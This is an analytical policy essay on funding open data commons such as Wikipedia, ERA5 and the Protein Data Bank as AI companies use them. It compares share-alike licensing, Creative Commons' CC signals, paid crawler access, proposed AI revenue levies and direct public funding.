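A volunteer who translates Wikipedia's English article on malaria into Swahili creates an adaptation and must publish it under the same licence. A company that trains a model on the article makes only small changes to some of the model's parameters. Creative Commons says that the article can currently be detected in the model only if the model reproduces recognisable passages.

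Szkalej and Senftleben, two legal scholars at the University of Amsterdam, studied share-alike licences under EU law in *Mapping the Impact of Share Alike/Copyleft Licensing on Machine Learning* (2024). They found significant problems with extending the licences' concept of "adapted material" to trained models and AI output. EU law also lets developers mine works for training, so they can use share-alike text without taking on the duty to share. Supporters of open licences could accept this, though share-alike would then have little effect on AI. Alternatively, they could reserve their copyright and offer a special licence that allows training if the developer releases the model on share-alike terms. That licence could also require the developer to bind its customers by contract to share the output.

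Somebody would have to reserve the rights, though, and the Wikimedia Foundation probably couldn't do it for Wikipedia's editors, who keep the copyright in what they write. Share-alike also gives developers a reason to keep their models private if it takes effect only on public sharing. A university that publishes its model's weights has shared the model, while a company that keeps the weights on its own servers and sells answers has not. Unless a court decided that the answers themselves were adaptations, the duty would fall mainly on developers who were already fairly open.

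### Facts, exceptions and fair use

Weather centres and scientific databases face a more basic obstacle, which is that copyright doesn't protect facts. Temperatures, atomic positions and DNA sequences have no author. The EU has a separate right that protects substantial investment in compiling a database, but its text-mining exceptions cover that right too. A share-alike licence on ERA5 would therefore probably not have forced Google to publish the weights of FGN. Creative Commons holds as a principle that facts should be free for everyone to use, and says that expanding copyright is not the way to protect the commons.

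Wikipedia's articles are under copyright, and whether training on them requires the copyright holder's permission depends on the country. American courts decide case by case whether training is fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission, according to Creative Commons' *Copyright and Generative AI* (2026). In the EU, anyone may mine lawfully accessed works for scientific research, and for other purposes unless the copyright holder has opted out in a machine-readable form.

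Non-commercial terms look stronger than share-alike terms because they apply even if the developer shares nothing. But they would also shut out many commercial users whom nobody is complaining about, such as a start-up that warns farmers of floods or a publisher that prints a Wikipedia table in a textbook. If the Protein Data Bank had imposed a legally enforceable non-commercial term, MIT's researchers could not have let companies use Boltz-1. Data under such a term would also no longer be open data.

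The term wouldn't stop training wherever a copyright exception applies. Creative Commons' *CC License Guidance*, released in September 2026, warns that a stricter licence may limit reuse by people without preventing use by AI. Some publishers have chosen stricter licences anyway. The Association for Computing Machinery, which publishes computer science research, now recommends a licence that bars both commercial use and adaptations, so nobody may publish a translation of a paper without permission.

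In *Wait, not like that*, the writer Molly White makes a more practical objection. Major AI companies already train on works whose owners have reserved all their rights, so she sees no sign that narrowing an open licence works. This could change if American courts ruled against the companies, since licences would then determine what they may use. White thinks it is probably best if the courts don't, because she fears stronger copyright would hurt creators too.

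### What became of CC signals

Creative Commons considered rewriting its licences for AI and decided against it. Its *Update on CC Signals* (2026) explains that the licences deliberately cover only copyright and related rights, and that nobody may call a work CC-licensed after adding their own restrictions. People rely on the licences meaning the same thing everywhere. Some Creative Commons supporters also regard any control over AI uses outside copyright as a betrayal, while others consider it essential.

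In June 2025 Creative Commons proposed a separate tool called CC signals, a set of standard requests that data holders could attach to their collections. A holder could ask developers for credit, or for money or help in kind. It could also ask them to support the wider "ecosystem" they benefit from, or to use the data only in open-source models, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Developers could ignore these requests. White had written before the launch that asking AI companies nicely would not work.

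By April 2026 Creative Commons had come to much the same view. The people it consulted had repeatedly said that signals without enforcement don't shift power. Creative Commons' *From Signals to Infrastructure* (2026) describes a legally enforceable replacement that would let a library or data repository set terms for access to a whole collection. Companies that download in bulk might face extra conditions, while public-interest uses would be exempt. Credit, previously one of the optional requests, would become a requirement.

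Creative Commons then scaled back the plan. After a London workshop where some participants dissented, *Takeaways from a London Workshop on CC Signals* reported in July that Creative Commons would develop the tool with a small group of pilot collections. Creative Commons says it met open knowledge organisations in Chicago on 2 and 3 November to refine the first version, and that it plans a test release in early 2027. It had originally promised a test version in November 2025. No collection can yet rely on the tool, and nobody knows whether a court would enforce it.

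Conditions on access work like a contract, so they can cover facts and don't depend on fair use. But a contract binds only those who agree to it. If a company accepts a library's terms and passes a copy to a second company, the second isn't bound by them. Landsat's advisers rejected a commercial fee for the same reason. So many copies of ERA5 and the Protein Data Bank are already in circulation that new terms would accomplish little. Access conditions would suit a library whose digitised photographs are on only one server, or a collection that changes every week.

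### Charging crawlers at the door

White prefers paid access of the kind Wikimedia Enterprise sells. She would back it with collective agreements, drawing on labour and contract law, that cover server costs, credit and reinvestment in the commons. Unions can bargain this way because employers continue to need their members' work. A question-and-answer site that keeps getting new posts has similar leverage, but an archive that a company copied three years ago has very little.

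New technical standards could help enforce such agreements. *How Rules for Publicly Available Data Are Shaping the Future of AI* (Castro, 2026), a paper for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, describes a proposal for crawlers to sign their requests cryptographically so that sites can check who sent them. The web also has a response code, 402, that means "Payment Required" but has long been neglected. Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, has been experimenting with ways for publishers to charge AI crawlers.

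Together these could let a library admit a historian's crawler free and charge a company's, which it can't do with robots.txt or a firewall. But a company that wants to avoid paying won't sign its crawler's requests, so the library would have to block all unsigned requests, including those from a doctoral student who had never heard of the system.

Castro opposes broad restrictions on publicly available data. He argues that they burden start-ups and smaller developers most and push AI work towards more permissive countries. He counts 40 notable AI models from the United States in 2025, 15 from China and three from the EU, and suggests that access to data may be one reason. The count is weak evidence, since American companies have far more money and computing power. Much of his paper also concerns rules on personal data, which hardly affect weather archives. His point about small firms is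 stronger, as the years when Landsat charged for images showed. Castro would instead protect developers from legal risk if they respect opt-outs and filter out sensitive personal information. This would let libraries refuse crawlers but would not provide them with funding.

### Levies on AI companies

A levy doesn't require anyone to prove which data went into which model. Open Future, the European think tank whose foundation paid for Szkalej and Senftleben's study, proposed one in June 2025. *Beyond AI and copyright* (Keller, 2025) would charge commercial AI systems trained on publicly available information. In July 2025 the economists Mariana Mazzucato and Fausto Gernone proposed a levy on the largest AI providers, in an essay quoted under Davriellelouna's forum post *AI Should Help Fund Creative Labor*. India's government published its own scheme in December 2025. AFP reported that in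 March 2026 Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI developer Mistral, called for a European levy, which Mistral wants set at 1.0 to 1.5 percent of revenue. The table compares these with the commons levy that Khattar and Kostakis want.

| Proposal | Who pays | Trigger | Who receives the money | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Future | Companies that sell AI services | Putting a service on the market | Creators, public broadcasters, heritage institutions, open platforms, public AI | Legislation |
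| Mazzucato and Gernone | The largest AI providers | Gross revenue | Creative work, through independent grant councils | A national or multilateral agency |
| Khattar and Kostakis | AI firms that draw heavily on the commons | Volume of use | Wikipedia and similar projects | Contracts and paid connections |
| Mistral | Operators of AI models in Europe, including foreign ones | Revenue | A European fund for new content and culture | Legislation |
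| India's working paper | AI developers | Revenue | Registered copyright holders, through collecting societies | A compulsory royalty |

In *Who Pays for the Commons* (Bot Populi, 2026), Keller argues for charging the levy when a company sells an AI service rather than when a developer trains a model. During training, nobody knows what the model will earn, and tracing its debt to millions of works would cost too much. Once a company sells a service, there is revenue to measure. A university that trained a model on Wikipedia and published it would owe nothing, while a company that built a paid assistant on that model would owe the levy. This protects research and open models better than a non-commercial licence, which would bind the university from the moment it copied the data.

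Mazzucato and Gernone would treat cultural works as a public good that everyone pays to sustain, rather than enforce intellectual property more strictly. Good Leadership's *AI Must Fund the Commons, Not Eat Them* summarises their objection that stricter enforcement would entrench "digital feudalism". Mazzucato and Gernone's levy would fall on gross revenue, so loss-making companies would pay too.

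Khattar and Kostakis propose charging by volume of use, which comes closest to covering the costs that crawlers impose, but they give no rate. A volume charge can raise little from a user who benefits greatly. Google needed ERA5 essentially once to train GraphCast, so a charge on downloads would have brought ECMWF very little. Khattar and Kostakis want paid connections and usage charges partly because donations are so unreliable. OpenSSL, software that protects much of the internet's traffic, depended on about $2,000 a year in donations when programmers found a serious flaw in it in 2014.

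### Government schemes

India's proposal would be the most far-reaching of the government schemes, because it would make payment compulsory and tie it to revenue. Keller welcomes that but objects that only registered copyright holders would be paid. India's weather service and any open database of facts would get nothing.

The scheme has also stalled. Its committee promised a second paper within two months but had still not published it in October 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). Meanwhile, the Delhi High Court has issued the first Indian decision on whether training infringes copyright, in the news agency ANI's case against OpenAI. The court departed from the government's paper and held that developing language models would become unviable if training required licences from many sources (Thyagarajan,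 in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*). That argument is much weaker against a single payment to one collecting body, which is roughly what the government had in mind.

A study for the European Parliament (2025) also favoured a compulsory licence, with a regulator setting the royalty. Its lowest-ranked option was an exception that lets owners opt out but offers them no payment, because opt-outs reduce the data available and nothing funds new work. The EU's present rule for commercial training fits that description. ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy* reports that the European Commission leans towards Mensch's idea. Mistral has its own reasons for wanting the levy, because Mensch complains that the opt-out system handicaps European developers against foreign rivals, who would also have to pay it.

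In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders published a bill in June 2026 that would take stock instead of revenue. Companies with more than $200 million in AI receipts would pay a one-time tax of 50 percent in shares to a sovereign wealth fund, according to Thomson Reuters' *Sanders Calls for Tax on Systemically Important AI Activity Payable in Equity*. Sanders gives much the same justification as Keller, saying that "AI is built on the collective knowledge of humanity". Taking shares would capture the value of companies whose revenue is still small, but it would be less closely linked than any of the levies to the people who produce the knowledge.

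### What a levy would raise

Mistral is a convenient example because its CEO, Mensch, has suggested a levy and has also told French lawmakers that the company's revenue target is €1 billion for the end of 2026 (French Tech Journal's *Mistral AI CEO Mensch to French Lawmakers*). The table compares what a levy on that revenue would raise with the roughly €59 million that the EU pays ECMWF each year for its Copernicus work, including ERA5.

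| Levy rate | Raised from €1 billion of revenue | Share of ECMWF's yearly Copernicus funding | Revenue needed to cover all of it |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | €1 million | 2% | €59 billion |
| 1.0% | €10 million | 17% | €5.9 billion |
| 1.5% | €15 million | 25% | €3.9 billion |

At the Cali Fund's rate of 0.1 percent, Mistral's payment would fund ECMWF's Copernicus services for six days. At 1 percent, it would fund them for two months, and would also be enough to replace the American Protein Data Bank centre's federal grant, which averages $9.9 million a year. These estimates are somewhat high, because a European levy might count only sales in Europe, and Mistral's sales figure is a target.

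The largest American developers would add much more revenue, but more recipients would share it. If AI companies earned €20 billion a year in Europe, a hypothetical figure, a 1 percent levy would raise €200 million. Splitting that equally among the five groups on Open Future's list would give each €40 million. That would be a large sum for open platforms, about a fifth of the Wikimedia Foundation's yearly revenue. It would make little difference to public broadcasters, since Germany's alone collect more than €8 billion a year in licence fees.

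Weather services and scientific databases don't appear on the list by name. Keller includes government data and publicly funded research in what AI companies draw on, and he would let public institutions share in the proceeds. A law could therefore cover weather services and databases. Mistral's fund and India's royalties would leave them out. As they stand, most of these plans would pay for journalism and art, and the producers of ERA5 would still depend on the EU's budget.

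Defining which revenue counts would be contentious. Google uses WeatherNext 3 in Search and Maps, which earn money from advertising. If only subscriptions to AI services counted, that use would be exempt, and if all Search revenue counted, the levy would become a tax on advertising. A levy on gross revenue can also tax the same sale twice. If a start-up pays a developer €60 for access to a model and sells a service built on it for €100, a 1 percent levy on both companies takes €1.60, but a large company that did everything itself would pay €1. Exempting small firms, as Mazzucato and Gernone's focus on the largest providers implies, would remove most of that unfairness.

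### Who would bear the cost

Companies may pass a levy on to customers. How much they pass on depends on competition. Suppose a developer with no close rivals charges €20 a month, each subscriber costs it €10 in computing, and demand falls in a straight line to zero at €30. With a levy at rate t, its most profitable price is

$$p = \frac{1}{2}\left(30 + \frac{10}{1-t}\right)$$

Without a levy, the monthly subscription price is €20. With a 1 percent levy, it is about €20.05, so the developer owes about 20 cents on each subscription and recovers 5 cents from the customer. If competition had driven the price down to the €20 cost of serving each subscriber, the price would rise to about €20.20 and customers would pay the whole levy. The objection that customers would pay is therefore weakest for the dominant companies that supporters most want to charge. Even if customers paid the whole levy,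 20 cents a month would be a modest contribution from people who benefit from the data.

Avoidance is a bigger worry. Castro's argument that strict rules drive developers abroad applies to restrictions on training, because a company can train its models anywhere. A levy on sales depends on where the customers are, so a company can't avoid it by moving its laboratory. But a government still has to collect the money from foreign companies. Kenya introduced a 1.5 percent tax on foreign digital services in 2021, and it raised only $5 million in 2024, according to Human Rights Watch's *Taxing Tech in Age of AI Could Fund Human Rights* (2026). That implies taxed sales of about $330 million. Austria's digital tax raised €124.1 million the same year, according to *Status of Key Digital Services Taxes* (2026) by CCIA, an association of technology companies. Austria's economy is only about four times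 the size of Kenya's, though the two taxes cover different services at different rates.

Political pressure can also defeat a levy that is workable in theory. Australia has drafted a 2 percent charge on large platforms that don't strike deals with news publishers, and President Trump has threatened tariffs on countries that tax American technology companies in this way (*Australia to charge big tech companies 2% levy* (2026)). A British proposal, *Creative Sovereignty as National Security* (2026), would make payment and audits a condition of selling AI in the country. Europe as a whole could probably enforce such a condition, but it would be riskier for Kenya because a developer might simply withdraw.

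Under Australia's levy design, a platform can reduce its bill by paying publishers directly, so the levy mainly serves to get platforms to negotiate. An AI levy could usefully give similar credit for payments to Wikimedia Enterprise or ECMWF's paid tiers. Producers with nothing to sell, such as the Protein Data Bank, would still need a share of the central fund. The law would also have to limit credit for gifts in kind, or companies would donate spare cloud computing and claim its list price.

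### Whether governments would cut their grants

A levy helps a public data producer only if the producer keeps its other income. If a government cuts an agency's grant by 70 cents for every euro of levy money, a €10 million levy payment leaves the agency with €3 million more and saves the treasury €7 million. The agency may later be worse off, because levy income will shrink if AI revenue falls and the government may not restore the grant.

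A levy on AI companies could hold down government grants, because a minister could tell parliament that AI companies now pay for the weather satellites. It would then drain money from the public data infrastructure it was meant to support. ECMWF's experience suggests that this risk is real, since its data sales held down grants in the same way and its member states feared having to pay more once the sales stopped.

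Keller says that levy money for public AI should complement public investment and not replace it, but he offers no mechanism to ensure this. Mazzucato and Gernone's grant councils would help, because a government setting an agency's budget would find it harder to count on multi-year grants from an independent body. The law could also stop levy payments to any agency whose government grant had fallen. That would deter some cuts, but when a government cut the grant anyway, the rule would punish the agency for the government's decision. An agency with a €90 million government grant and €10 million from the levy would lose €15 million if its government cut the grant by €5 million.

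Levy money might be safest spent on things that governments have never funded properly, such as the yearly running costs of weather stations in poor countries, because it would displace less government funding. SOFF's $50 million a year is also small enough for a levy to cover, and the stations improve the forecasts that AI companies sell.

### Public funding and public AI

A government could increase grants instead of imposing a levy. The EU pays ECMWF €59 million a year for its Copernicus work, about 13 cents per EU resident, so Europe doesn't need AI companies' money to afford it. Direct funding requires no definition of AI revenue and no proof of which companies used which data, and it can support factual data as easily as novels. The levy's main advantage is fairness. It might also be easier to pass, since voters may prefer a charge on AI companies to higher taxes, and its income would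 grow with the industry. Direct funding is only as secure as the government behind it, as FlyBase's curators discovered, but a government could also repeal a levy.

Others want governments to build AI themselves. The Public AI Network (2024), which calls for AI as "infrastructure for the common good", wants the results to be permanent public goods. Keller would spend part of his levy on publicly controlled models, datasets and services. He thinks paying producers would solve only half the problem if a few companies still controlled access to knowledge. He concedes that a levy alone couldn't pay for public AI, and that the scale probably requires a group of countries such as the EU.

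ECMWF's AIFS shows that public AI can work when the model is cheap to train and a public body already has the data and the experts. A general-purpose chatbot needs far more computing and competes with companies that spend heavily to improve theirs every few months. Funding public AI could also use up most of a levy's proceeds before any reached the producers of the data. A publicly funded assistant that answered a question about malaria from Wikipedia's article would give the reader as little reason to visit Wikipedia as ChatGPT does, though the assistant's public owners could at least require a prominent link.
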